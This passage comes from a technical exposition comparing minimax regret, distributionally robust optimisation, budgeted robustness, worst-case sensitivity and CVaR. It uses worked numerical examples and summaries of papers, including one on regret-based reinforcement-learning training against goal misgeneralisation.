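C has the best worst-case expected performance, but A has the smallest worst-case regret. Under the worst distribution for A, adverse conditions have a probability of 0.6 and A averages 44 tasks, 5 fewer than C, which is the best configuration under that distribution. C's regret is largest when adverse conditions never occur. It then completes 10 fewer tasks than A, but this gap doesn't affect the worst-case average. A has the smallest worst-case regret up to a radius of 0.6, twice the radius at which it stops having the best worst-case average.

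### Losses that no configuration can remove

A configuration can have a high expected loss under a distribution because it suits that distribution badly, or because the outcomes are so noisy that even the best possible forecast would often be wrong. Worst-case loss does not distinguish between these causes. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, prove that this can lead to a poor choice, using an example small enough to check by hand.

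The operator has to forecast a quantity with a single number, and the loss is the squared error. Under the distribution P₁ the quantity is always 0.1. Under P₂ it is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its mean is 0.5. Only two forecasts are available, 0.3 and 0.6. Their expected losses are:

- 0.3 under P₁: (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04
- 0.6 under P₁: (0.6 − 0.1)² = 0.25
- 0.3 under P₂: ½ × 0.3² + ½ × 0.7² = 0.29
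- 0.6 under P₂: ½ × 0.6² + ½ × 0.4² = 0.26

The lowest available loss is 0.04 under P₁ and 0.26 under P₂. Subtracting these gives the regrets:

| Forecast | Worst loss | Regret under P₁ | Regret under P₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

Minimising the worst loss, as DRO does, selects the forecast 0.6, which has a largest regret of 0.21. Minimising the largest regret selects 0.3 and reduces that figure to 0.03. Every forecast's loss under P₂ includes 0.25 from the variance of the outcome, which is effectively a coin toss. This makes P₂ the worse distribution for both forecasts, so the losses under P₁ don't affect DRO's choice, even though the forecasts differ most there.

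The same thing can happen whenever the loss is a squared error. Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, start from a standard decomposition:

expected squared loss = average squared distance from the true conditional mean + average variance of the outcome around that mean

The conditional mean is the average outcome for cases with given features. The variance term is the same for every model, so it doesn't affect which model is chosen in ordinary training on one distribution. But it can differ between distributions, so when the operator takes a maximum over them, it can determine which distribution has the largest loss. Regret removes the variance term, leaving the model's squared distance from the conditional mean minus that of the best available model for that distribution. If the available models include the conditional mean, minimising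 the largest regret is the same as minimising the largest distance from the conditional mean.

This argument is strong if the operator wants an accurate model, but weaker if people suffer the loss itself. Suppose P₁ and P₂ describe two groups of patients. Under the forecast 0.6, the second group still has the higher loss (0.26 against 0.25), and someone who prioritizes the worst-off might accept a large increase for the first group to get a small reduction for the second. A contract that caps expected loss at 0.27 also counts the loss due to noise, and only the forecast 0.6 satisfies it.

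### A case where regret chooses worse

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example that favours worst-case loss, using three configurations, here called F, G and H. H's loss under P₁ is slightly above 0.5 and is listed as 0.51 in the table.

| Configuration | Loss under P₁ | Loss under P₂ | Worst loss | Regret under P₁ | Regret under P₂ | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
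| G | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| H | 0.51 | 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects G, which is better than H by 0.01 under P₁ and worse by 0.5 under P₂. Worst-case loss selects H. Agarwal and Zhang call H arguably the right choice, which seems reasonable.

F causes the problem. Nobody would install it, but compared with its zero loss under P₁, G and H look almost equally bad there. Without F, H's largest regret would be 0.01 and the rule would pick H, so this is another case of a rejected option changing the choice.

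Agarwal and Zhang suggest that real problems can look like this when the best model varies greatly between distributions, possibly because of overfitting. A flexible model can memorise a small group's records and reach a near-zero loss on them that no model could match on new patients. An operator can reduce this risk by measuring the best achievable loss on records kept out of training. It should also look at the whole table before acting on a difference as small as that between 0.50 and 0.51.

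### What a sample can guarantee

In practice the operator has to estimate these losses from data. Agarwal and Zhang assume that it has n records from a training distribution and a finite list of candidate distributions, each of which reweights the training distribution without making any case more than B times as likely. They prove that, with high probability, the model with the smallest largest regret on the sample satisfies the following under every candidate:

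regret ≤ smallest achievable largest regret + a term of order B/√n

The proof requires that the loss lie between 0 and 1 and change at a limited rate as the prediction changes. The last term also grows with the complexity of the model class and, slowly, with the number of candidates. As with a KL ball, the guarantee doesn't cover cases that the training distribution excludes.

The bound is more useful when its first term is small. This happens when some model does nearly as well as possible under every candidate distribution, and the operator will then find one about as good. The first term is large, and the guarantee weak, when no single model can do this.

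The comparable bound for DRO limits the loss under every distribution to the smallest achievable worst-case loss plus the same kind of error. Suppose the same model is best in two hospitals, and the variance of the outcome is 0.01 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Minimax regret then guarantees a loss close to 0.01 in the first hospital, while the bound for DRO guarantees only that the loss there is at most about 0.2.

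For squared loss, the error term improves to order B/n if the class of models is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. With B = 2 and 10,000 records, and ignoring constants, the term falls from 0.02 to 0.0002. DRO's worst-case loss does not improve this way in general. Agarwal and Zhang construct a case with two distributions in which its gap from the best possible value shrinks no faster than about 1/√n. They explain that regret varies much less from sample to sample than raw loss does. Much of the noise cancels when one model's loss is subtracted from another's on the same records.

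One extreme candidate with a large B weakens the bound for all the others. Agarwal and Zhang address this by dividing each candidate's regret by a scale that is larger for candidates further from the training data. If a single model is best under all the candidates, the error for each candidate then depends only on its own B.

### The cost of subtracting the best achievable loss

To find the minimax regret model, Agarwal and Zhang set up a game between a player who trains models and an opponent who puts weights on the candidate distributions:

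1. For each candidate, train a model and record its loss as the best achievable.
2. Give every candidate the same weight.
3. Train a model on the weighted mix of candidates.
4. Multiply each candidate's weight by exp(η × the new model's regret under it), where η is a small step size, and rescale the weights to add up to one.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then use a random draw from all the models trained along the way.

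In the forecasting example, the player selects 0.3 in the first rounds. This forecast has regret only under P₂, so the weight on P₂ rises. Once that weight passes 0.875, the forecast 0.6 has the lower weighted loss, so the player selects it, and its regret of 0.21 under P₁ shifts weight back to P₁. Over many rounds, the player selects 0.3 about seven times in eight. This mix has a largest regret of about 0.026, slightly lower than that of 0.3 alone. If step 4 used losses instead of regrets, the weight on P₂ would keep rising, because both forecasts have a higher loss under P₂, and the player would settle on 0.6.

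After T rounds with m candidates, the remaining error is at most 2B√(ln m / T). Agarwal and Zhang suggest running n² rounds for n records to make this error as small as the sampling error. With 1,000 records, that means a million rounds, each with a complete training run, and the computation also grows in proportion to m.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization*, reduce the computation by replacing the complete training runs with small updates on fresh samples ("excess risk" is another name for regret). For each distribution, they use T samples to train a model, another T to estimate that model's loss, and a final T to play the game with the estimates. This takes 3mT samples, compared with mT for a standard version of group DRO. With ten hospitals and T = 100,000, that is 3 million records instead of 1 million. The error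 shrinks at the same rate as in group DRO, so using regret instead of loss multiplies the data requirement by a constant. They note that the middle stage can be left out.

This method requires the operator to fix T in advance and produces no usable model until the last stage. Zhang and colleagues therefore also give a version that runs all the stages at once. It trains a specialist model for each distribution alongside the shared one, and uses the specialist's current loss as the estimate of the best achievable loss. The operator therefore has to maintain m extra models. A half-trained specialist makes regret look smaller than it is, but this bias shrinks fast enough that the convergence rate barely changes. Their proofs assume convex losses, so they don't cover neural networks.

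Hastings and colleagues found a way to avoid estimating the best achievable loss. In their method, the opponent tries to predict the model's errors. If h(X) is the model's prediction and Y the outcome, the opponent looks for the function f that maximises

E[ 2(Y − h(X)) · f(X) − f(X)² ]

Since f depends only on the features X, it cannot predict noise, and Y can be replaced by its conditional mean h₀(X). Completing the square turns the expression into

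E[ (h₀ − h)² − (h₀ − h − f)² ]

The opponent's best choice is f = h₀ − h, which makes the second term zero and the value equal to the squared distance from the truth. The noise therefore drops out without having to be measured. In theory the method still needs an opponent for every distribution, but Hastings and colleagues simplify it for neural networks. They report shorter running times and comparable performance on synthetic data and on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. The equivalence with minimax regret holds only for squared loss.

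### Regret against the best average or against hindsight

The regrets so far are ex-ante regrets, which compare a configuration with the best one for a distribution. Ex-post regret is a stricter standard that compares it with the best one for the conditions that actually occur. In the running example, A has an ex-post regret of 25 in adverse conditions and 0 otherwise. At a total-variation radius of 0.5, its largest average ex-post regret is 0.6 × 25 = 15, while C's is always 10. Minimizing worst-case ex-post regret therefore leads to C, whereas minimizing worst-case ex-ante regret leads to A.

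*Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (2021) computes regret in each context by subtracting the best loss achievable in that context from the actual loss, then takes the worst average regret over a confidence set of context distributions. *A Distributionally Robust Approach to Regret Optimal Control using the Wasserstein Distance* (2023) compares a controller with one that knows every future disturbance from the start, and turns the problem into a semidefinite program, a convex form that standard software can solve.

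Ex-post regret is easier to compute because it is ordinary DRO with a modified loss. But it also includes regret that comes from not knowing the future, which a better estimate of the distribution would not remove. Even at a radius of zero, A has an ex-post regret of 2.5 tasks, although no configuration has a higher expected performance under the nominal distribution.

Fiechtner and Blanchet (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization*, study the ex-ante version for Wasserstein balls. Their main example is a newspaper seller who buys copies at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. They drew 1,000 values from this distribution and computed three orders, using a 2-Wasserstein ball with a radius of 10 for the two robust ones:

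| Rule | Copies ordered | Worst expected profit | Best expected profit | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected profit on the sample | 116.60 | 167.36 | 206.07 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 204.53 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 206.39 | 3.07 |

Compared with the non-robust order, the DRO order raises the worst expected profit by only 0.21 but increases the largest regret by 2.75. The DRO order is smaller because low demand is the worst case for any order. The minimax regret order is larger because an unsold copy costs 0.1 while a missed sale costs 1.9. It is set so that ordering too much under the worst low-demand distribution causes the same regret as ordering too little under the worst high-demand one.

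These prices are unusually lopsided, which favors the argument. With a higher purchase price, the minimax regret order can fall as the radius grows. Fiechtner and Blanchet mention the criticism that robust-regret models may allow decisions to become more optimistic as the ambiguity set grows. They reply that the direction of the change should depend on how the possible gains compare with the possible losses. That seems right for a newspaper seller, but it would be less reassuring if the benefits of a bold choice were easier to estimate than the harms.

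Fiechtner and Blanchet also identify problems in which minimax regret leads to the same choice as the non-robust method. Suppose the loss is (x − z)², where x is the operator's forecast of z. Under a distribution with mean μ, the regret of x is (x − μ)². A Wasserstein ball of radius r contains distributions whose means lie up to r above or below the nominal mean, so the nominal mean minimizes the largest regret. They prove that the two choices match at every radius for unconstrained, strictly convex quadratic losses if the Wasserstein order is 2 or higher. For other smooth losses with a single best configuration, the minimax regret choice moves away from the non-robust one more slowly than in proportion to the radius, while DRO's choice typically moves in proportion to it. An operator with a smooth loss and a small radius can therefore often skip the regret calculation.

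Ex-ante regret is often hard to compute in the cases where it would matter. Fiechtner and Blanchet prove that computing it is NP-hard for losses that are the maximum of several linear functions, even though DRO and ex-post regret are tractable for the same losses. The difficulty is that the calculation must search jointly over distributions and the rival configuration that does best under each, and this joint problem can have many local maxima that are not global. They provide exact algorithms for problems of moderate size and a convex approximation whose error is at most proportional to the radius of the set of distributions. In their experiments on ordering and investment problems, the approximation stayed close to the exact answer wherever they could compute both.

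### Choosing a policy for a new population

Governments often have trial results from other countries and none from their own. Ishihara and Kitagawa (2021), in *Evidence Aggregation for Treatment Choice*, used minimax regret to decide whether such a government should adopt a job-training programme. They took 14 estimates of the effect of training on employment from eight papers on randomised trials in eight countries, including Argentina, Jordan, Turkey and the United States. Some papers had separate estimates for men and women or for different ages.

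The planner adopts the programme if a weighted average of the estimates exceeds its cost, so she has to choose the weights. Ishihara and Kitagawa described each population by sex, age, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), economic growth and unemployment. They assumed that the effects in two populations can differ by at most a constant times the distance between their descriptions. The weighted average then has a standard deviation s, from sampling error, and a largest possible bias b, from differences between populations. The largest regret is

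s · η(b/s), where η(a) = max over t ≥ 0 of t · Φ(a − t)

Here t is the size of the true net effect in units of s, and Φ(a − t) is the probability, under the worst bias, that the average has the wrong sign. As t grows, a wrong decision loses more but becomes less likely, so regret is small for very small and very large effects and largest at an intermediate size.

They compared the resulting weights with weights that minimise the worst-case mean squared error of the estimate and with weights from a Bayesian model. The target populations were women aged 25 and over in Japan, the United Kingdom and Peru in 2010. The table gives the weighted averages in percentage points of employment.

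| Target | Minimax regret | Minimax squared error | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| United Kingdom | 7.8 | 5.9 | 2.6 |
| Peru | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.5 |

The difference could change a decision. If training cost $1,500 per person and a year's salary was $30,000, the programme would have to raise employment by 5 percentage points to pay for itself. A planner using minimax regret would then adopt it in Japan, but a planner using either of the other two rules would not. The squared-error rule's largest regret was 11% to 22% above the minimum, and the Bayesian rule's was 2.6 to 3.4 times the minimum. However, these ratios compare the rules on maximum regret, which minimax regret is designed to minimise, and a planner who believed the Bayesian prior would have no reason to prefer the other weights.

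Minimax regret emphasizes bias more, so it relies on the most similar populations. For Japan, over 60% of the weight goes to a single American estimate of 7.1 points, which has a standard error of 4.6 and so is compatible with no effect. For Peru, most of the weight goes to one estimate from Argentina. The answer also depends on the assumed limit on how much effects can differ. Ishihara and Kitagawa set this limit by cross-validation and acknowledge that they have no theoretical justification for this. Their method does not correct for publication bias, and they did not test whether the recommended choices would have turned out better.

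### Training on environments chosen for high regret

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, often in simulated environments whose layout varies. The agent's policy, the rule that maps its observations to actions, is the configuration being chosen, and each layout, or level, is a possible condition of use. The usual method, domain randomisation, trains the agent on levels drawn from a fixed distribution to maximise average reward.

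Many of the levels where an agent scores worst might be impossible, so training on them might teach it little. A maze with no route to the goal gives every policy a score of zero. Like a noisy distribution, it has a high loss that training cannot reduce, but its regret is zero. In 2020 Michael Dennis and colleagues proposed training on levels that maximise regret instead. In their method, PAIRED, a second agent also attempts each level, and its score indicates what the first agent could have achieved. An adversary builds levels on which the second agent does much better than the first.

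Dennis and his co-workers wanted agents that learn faster and cope better with new levels. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues asked whether this kind of training also prevents goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. In one of their environments, a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

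Domain randomisation can provably produce a policy that always goes to the corner, even when the cheese is elsewhere in some training levels. Suppose rewards are scaled so that each level is worth at most 1, and let α be the share of training levels in which the cheese is not in the corner. The corner policy loses at most 1 on those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. If training can stop once the average is within 0.01 of the best, and α is below 0.01, then it can end with the corner policy, which fails when the distribution shifts to levels with the cheese elsewhere.

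Minimax regret excludes that policy, because one level with the cheese elsewhere is enough to give it a high regret. The guarantee is unusually strong here because a policy that can see the whole level can in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero. Any policy within 0.01 of that minimum is therefore within 0.01 of optimal under every distribution of levels. Configurations A, B and C cannot adapt to conditions in this way, which is why the lowest maximum regret among them was 10 over the whole table. If the agent sees only part of the level, the bound must also include any unavoidable regret.

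Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small grid worlds, with α from 0.00001 to 0.1. They compared domain randomisation with PLR and ACCEL, two successors of PAIRED. PLR keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes random edits to those levels. Both methods require the best achievable score on each level, which the researchers either calculated exactly or estimated from the highest score the agent had reached on that level.

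Agents trained with domain randomisation learned the wrong goal until α reached about 10% in two of the environments and 1% in the third. With the cheese in the corner, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at an α of 1%. Agents trained by ACCEL with the exact best score learned the right goal in every environment at every positive α tested, the smallest of which was one level in 100,000.

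The results were worse when the best possible score was an estimate. In one of the two environments where domain randomisation had needed 10%, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels have many chests and few keys, while the levels that reveal the wrong goal have few chests and many keys. An agent rarely scores highly on the revealing levels by luck, so its best past score is below the best possible score and the estimated regret is too low. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomisation because it had more freedom to modify levels, so the biased estimates distorted its choice of levels more.

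The adversary also has to be able to produce the revealing levels. When α was zero, ACCEL learned the right goal only if its edits could create such levels. The reward has to be correct in those levels too. That may be hard to ensure outside a grid world, because designers are most likely to misspecify the reward for situations they did not expect.

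## How much average performance to give up

If the nominal distribution is right, an operator completes an average of 71.5 tasks per 100 with C, compared with 79 with A. This loss of 7.5 tasks is C's price of robustness. B's is 26 tasks, about a third of A's output. In adverse conditions, C completes 15 more tasks than A, and B completes 25 more.

However, an operator considering B or C presumably doubts the nominal distribution. If the probability of adverse conditions is really 0.4, C matches A's average performance, and at higher probabilities C does better.

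### Limiting how much can go wrong at once

The term "price of robustness" comes from a 2004 paper of the same name by Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, who wanted robust optimisation to give up less performance. They introduced a budget, Γ, which limits how many uncertain quantities can take their worst values at once. Soyster's original version of robust optimisation had no such limit.

In one of their examples, a carrier chooses from 200 items to load as much value as possible without exceeding a weight limit of 4,000. The true weight of each item can differ from its estimate by up to 10%. Let aᵢ be the estimated weight of item i and dᵢ the largest possible error, and let xᵢ be 1 if the carrier loads the item and 0 if not. The load then has to satisfy

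Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ + (sum of the Γ largest values of dᵢxᵢ) ≤ 4,000

With Γ = 0 the carrier ignores the errors, and with Γ = 200 it uses Soyster's method. If Γ is not a whole number, one more item can be overweight by part of its possible error.

| Budget Γ | Value of the load | Price of robustness | Upper limit on the chance of an overweight load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | None | No useful limit |
| 2.8 | 5,585 | 0.13% | 45% |
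| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | 0.57% |
| 82 | 5,408 | 3.29% | 5 in a billion |
| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | 0 |

The carrier can reduce the risk to about half a percent for less than a third of the price of full protection. It doesn't have to prepare for 200 overweight items because independent errors mostly cancel out. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of an overweight load is at most about

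1 − Φ( (Γ − 1)/√n )

where n is the number of uncertain quantities and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a given level of risk, the budget therefore grows with √n, while Soyster's protection grows with n. Suppose 100 customers each send between 50 and 150 requests a second. Protection against every customer peaking together requires capacity for 15,000 requests. With Γ = 24, capacity for 11,200 is enough, and the chance of overload is at most about 1%.

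The 1% figure assumes that customers' traffic varies independently. If all the customers are shops and a public holiday raises their traffic together, many more than 24 may peak at once. The formula can also be too cautious, because it counts every uncertain quantity whether or not the solution uses it. A load of only 30 items would be fully protected at Γ = 36.8, so the carrier would give up as much average performance as if it had planned for the worst case. Later versions let the budget depend on how many items the solution includes.

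### Worst-case sensitivity

With DRO, the operator controls the price through the radius of the ambiguity set. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, complain that researchers in this field optimise robustness without measuring it. They propose a measure called worst-case sensitivity. If V(r, x) is the worst expected loss of configuration x over a set of radius r, then

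sensitivity of x = limit, as r falls to 0, of [ V(r, x) − V(0, x) ] / g(r)

V(0, x) is the expected loss under the nominal distribution. The function g(r) is √r for smooth φ-divergences, such as KL and chi-squared, and r for the other sets they study. For small radii this gives

worst expected loss ≈ nominal expected loss + g(r) × sensitivity

An operator who uses DRO with a small set is therefore trading average performance against sensitivity, and the radius sets the rate of exchange.

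Total variation is the easiest case. Nature moves probability from a configuration's best condition to its worst, so the sensitivity is the range of the losses: 70 for A, 10 for B and 45 for C, the numbers that multiplied r in the earlier formulas. The approximation is exact in this example until r reaches 0.7. (Gotoh and his co-authors measure total variation on a scale twice as long, so their sensitivity is half the range.)

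If the set uses the chi-squared divergence, nature does more damage by adjusting every probability a little. In the worst distribution, as long as no probability becomes negative,

P(s) = P₀(s) × [ 1 + √r × (loss under s − mean loss) / standard deviation of the loss ]

The worst-case distribution makes conditions with above-average losses more likely, in proportion to how far above average they are. This gives the earlier formula, the nominal mean plus √r times the standard deviation, so the standard deviation is the sensitivity of the worst-case mean loss to √r. For other smooth divergences, the sensitivity is a multiple of the standard deviation, such as √2 times it for KL.

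How small the radius must be for the approximation to be accurate depends on the problem. At a KL radius of 0.01, the approximation gives A a worst expected loss of 24.0 tasks, close to the exact figure of about 24.1. At 0.15, it gives 32.6 instead of 34.5. The approximation's penalty on sensitivity is proportional to the square root of the radius, so dividing a small radius by four only halves the penalty.

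The table gives the sensitivities of the three configurations for five kinds of set.

| What the set allows | What sensitivity measures | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation up to r | Highest loss minus lowest | 70 | 10 | 45 |
| Chi-squared divergence up to r | Standard deviation | 21.2 | 3.3 | 14.5 |
| A share r of cases from any conditions | Highest loss minus mean | 59 | 8 | 36.5 |
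| Each condition at most 1 + r times as likely | Mean loss minus lowest | 11 | 2 | 8.5 |
| 1-Wasserstein distance up to r steps | Steepest rise in loss per step | 50 | 5 | 25 |

All five measure how spread out the losses are. Gotoh and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, sensitivity in general measures spread. It is zero only if the loss never varies, and adding the same amount to every loss doesn't change it. A consistently bad configuration can therefore score well on sensitivity, as it can on the planners' measures of spread, so the operator has to look at the average as well.

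The fourth set's measure depends on how good the best condition is, not on how bad the worst one is. The worst-case distribution takes probability from the best condition and makes every other condition slightly more likely, up to the limit. At a small radius, it can't concentrate on the worst condition, so a different set would better suit an operator who fears rare disasters.

### The frontier

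Plotting each configuration's average against its sensitivity gives a frontier of configurations for which any gain on one measure requires a loss on the other. With total variation, the frontier in the running example has three points: A averages 79 tasks with a range of 70, C averages 71.5 with a range of 45, and B averages 53 with a range of 10.

Going from A to C lowers the average by 7.5 tasks and the range by 25, or 0.3 tasks per unit of range. Going from C to B lowers the average by 18.5 tasks and the range by 35, or about 0.53 tasks per unit. The operator's choice under DRO changes when the radius passes each of these ratios, because the radius is the largest drop in the average that the operator will accept for each unit of reduction in the range.

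Varying the radius does not always find every configuration on the frontier. Suppose a fourth configuration averages 62 tasks and has a range of 30. None of the other three beats it on both measures, but DRO doesn't select it at any radius. It scores higher than C only when r exceeds 0.63, and by then B already scores higher than both. An operator with a short list should therefore plot every configuration, not just the ones DRO selects.

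Gotoh and colleagues illustrate the frontier with a retailer who buys items at 2 and sells them at 10. Unsold items are worthless, and the retailer loses another 4 for each item that customers want but can't get. Nine times out of ten, demand comes from a distribution with a mean of 10, and otherwise from one with a mean of 100. Ordering 24 items gives the highest average profit over 100 simulated demands. With that order, the retailer loses 48 if nobody buys anything and 912 if 300 customers turn up.

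The order depends on the ambiguity set. A large chi-squared set raises it to 44, which reduces the losses from high demand. The set that limits how much more likely each condition can become lowers the order to 18, which narrows the gap between average and best results but leaves the retailer more exposed to high demand. A 1-Wasserstein set leaves the order at 24 over a wide range of radii, because its sensitivity is the same for every order between the lowest and highest recorded demands. Gotoh and his co-authors therefore advise examining the losses from the non-robust choice first, then choosing a set whose sensitivity measures the part of the distribution that causes concern.

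The paper describes the price of robustness in this example as high. With a small chi-squared set, sensitivity falls 10%, from 211 to 190, while average profit falls 22%, from 13.2 to 10.3. The percentages make the trade look worse than it is, because average profit is much smaller than the spread of results. In absolute terms, the retailer gives up 2.9 of average profit to reduce sensitivity by 21.

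The retailer can also try to change the frontier. Suppose it pays a supplier in advance for the right to return unsold items at 0.75 each. If the fee equals the average total refund, average profit stays the same. With an order of 44, the contract reduces sensitivity from 186 to 178 because it brings in money when sales are low. Gotoh and colleagues acknowledge that a real supplier would charge more.

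The contract doesn't help with the largest losses, however, because they occur when demand exceeds the retailer's stock, leaving it with nothing to return after paying the fee. An option to buy extra stock at short notice would deal with these losses more directly. A retailer that looked only at the standard deviation could miss this difference, because the standard deviation can fall even if the largest losses don't.

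### Setting the radius

Many researchers choose the radius so that the ambiguity set contains the true distribution with a probability of 90%, 95% or 99%. If the set does contain the true distribution, the configuration's expected loss can't exceed the computed worst case. But a configuration chosen using a 95% set may not perform well in use, because researchers calculate the radius without considering the loss.

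A set that is likely to contain the whole distribution is usually larger than it needs to be to bound one average loss. Suppose the operator has 1,000 records spread over k possible conditions. The 95% chi-squared set has a radius of about the 95th percentile of the chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, divided by 1,000. This adds about 0.08 standard deviations to the average loss with three conditions and 0.26 with 50. If the operator only wanted a 95% upper limit on the expected loss of one configuration chosen in advance, 0.05 standard deviations would be enough, however many conditions there were. The larger set also covers errors in the probabilities that have little or no effect on the loss.

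Coverage also accounts only for the error from a limited sample. As records accumulate, the 95% set shrinks towards a single distribution. If the customers are about to change, an operator with a million old records has a tiny set around the old customers' distribution, and the 95% coverage does not apply to the new distribution.

The operator can also start from a target for the expected loss, as in info-gap decision theory, and find the largest radius at which some configuration still meets it. This works well if a contract or a budget supplies the target. Otherwise the target is as arbitrary as a radius chosen directly.

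Machine-learning researchers usually set such parameters by testing. They fit a model for each of several values and keep the value whose model does best on records left out of the fitting (cross-validation) or on samples drawn at random from the existing records (the bootstrap). In an earlier paper, *Calibration of Distributionally Robust Empirical Optimization Models* (2017), Gotoh, Kim and Lim tried the bootstrap on two problems. They used a version of DRO that subtracts a penalty for divergence instead of fixing a radius. Its parameter δ controls robustness, with larger values giving more.

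One problem was classifying breast tumours by logistic regression from 569 records. The average result was best at δ = 0.2, where it was only 1.1% better than the non-robust model's, but the variance of the results was 33% lower. At δ = 0.4, the average was about the same as the non-robust model's, and the variance was almost 40% lower.

The other problem was to divide money among ten assets using 50 months of returns. The average was highest at δ = 0, although robustness might be expected to improve the average with so few records. An operator that tuned for the average would therefore have chosen no protection. Yet compared with δ = 0, δ = 3 lowered the variance by 42% and expected utility by 0.07%. The usual 90%, 95% and 99% coverage levels gave too much protection and produced very conservative portfolios.

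Gotoh and colleagues show that this pattern is general for smooth problems with concave rewards. The non-robust solution maximizes the average, so the average is almost flat around it. A small step away lowers the average in proportion to the square of the step, while the variance falls in proportion to the step itself. Halving the step therefore divides the loss in average performance by four but the reduction in variance only by two, so the first bit of protection lowers the average very little. This applies only to settings that the operator can adjust gradually. An operator that must install A, B or C everywhere can't take a small step, and its first bit of protection lowers the average by 7.5 tasks.

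### Why robustness rarely improves the average

Researchers often test a robust method by checking whether it lowers average loss on new data from the same source. Lam (2021) proves in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* that robust methods can gain little on this measure when the sample is large. He compares the plain method, which minimises average loss over the sample, with any regularised or robust version whose adjustment shrinks to zero as the sample grows. The plain method's regret is at least as good as the adjusted version's, both on average and under any convex rule that penalises large regrets more heavily, up to an error that becomes negligible in large samples.

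The plain method's error comes from random variation in the sample. Lam proves that the adjustment leaves the main part of this variation unchanged and adds a bias. The bias increases the average regret and may also make the regret more variable.

Suppose the operator must forecast a quantity with a true mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the loss is the squared error. If it forecasts the average of n records, its expected regret is 1/n. Shrinking this forecast towards zero adds some bias but reduces the variance, and the best amount of shrinkage lowers the expected regret to 1/(n + 1). This is an improvement of 9% with 10 records but a negligible 0.1% with 1,000. The operator would have to know the true mean already to find the best amount.

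Lam's theorem requires a smooth problem and many more records than adjustable parameters, so it doesn't cover small samples or models with a huge number of parameters. Lam says he does not mean to discredit other methods where these conditions fail. The theorem also assumes that the records come from the distribution the operator will face. After a distribution shift, the plain method minimises the wrong average, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer it.

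According to work that Gotoh and colleagues cite, an operator can reduce its average loss slightly by optimising against the best distribution in the set instead of the worst. But this choice makes the configuration more sensitive to errors in the nominal distribution. An operator that judged methods only by their average on familiar data could therefore end up less robust than it started.

### Weighting the average and the worst case

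The most direct compromise is to give a weight w to the worst case and 1 − w to the average:

score of x = (1 − w) × expected performance + w × worst case

A scores 79 − 59w, C scores 71.5 − 36.5w and B scores 53 − 8w. A ranks first until w reaches 1/3, C from there to about 0.65, and B above that. This score uses all the figures in the row and the operator's probabilities, whereas Hurwicz's rule combines only the best and worst figures.

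The weighted score is also a form of DRO, because it equals the worst expected performance when a share w of cases can come from any conditions and the rest follow the nominal distribution. An operator that sets w to 0.2 is therefore preparing for one case in five to come from the worst conditions in the table.

Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, study a more general version. They replace the worst case with the worst expected loss over an ambiguity set 𝒫:

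minimise over x: (1 − θ) × nominal expected loss + θ × worst expected loss over 𝒫

At θ = 0 the operator trusts its nominal distribution completely, and at θ = 1 it uses ordinary DRO. In the running example, with a total-variation radius of 0.5, the operator chooses A until θ reaches 0.6 and C above that. B never ranks first. Here, mixing with θ has the same effect as multiplying the radius by θ.

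The mixture is more useful for sets that have no radius. In the earlier server example, the operator knew only that the load averaged 100 requests a second, and the worst-case probability of overload was 25%. If the operator estimates a probability of 0.1% from its records, mixing the two with θ = 0.1 gives about 2.6%. It can reduce θ as its records accumulate, so that its choice approaches the best one for the true distribution. The moment set alone would not guarantee this. Tsang and Shehadeh mention an earlier study of disaster relief in which such a mixture led to a less conservative plan than DRO did, and to a better response after the disaster than the plan based on the sample average.

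They also prove that, under mild conditions, some value of θ makes the computed loss an unbiased estimate of the lowest achievable expected loss. Averaging over past records tends to make the best configuration look better than it is (the optimizer's curse), and a large ambiguity set makes it look worse, so a value in between can be right on average. An unbiased estimate helps with budgeting, but the correct θ depends on the true distribution, and a θ that forecasts the loss accurately may not lead to the best configuration.

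### Averaging over the worst cases

An operator may find the single worst condition too extreme and the overall average too lenient. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages over the worst fraction of cases instead. If the operator picks a fraction β, then for losses

CVaR = min over γ of { γ + (1/β) × E[ max(loss − γ, 0) ] }

The best γ is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction. For A with β = 0.25, the worst quarter of cases consists of all the adverse cases (10% of the total) and some of the shifted cases (another 15%). The loss at the edge is 30 unfinished tasks, so the formula gives 30 + 4 × 0.1 × 50 = 50 unfinished tasks. A and C each complete 50 tasks on average in their worst quarter of cases.

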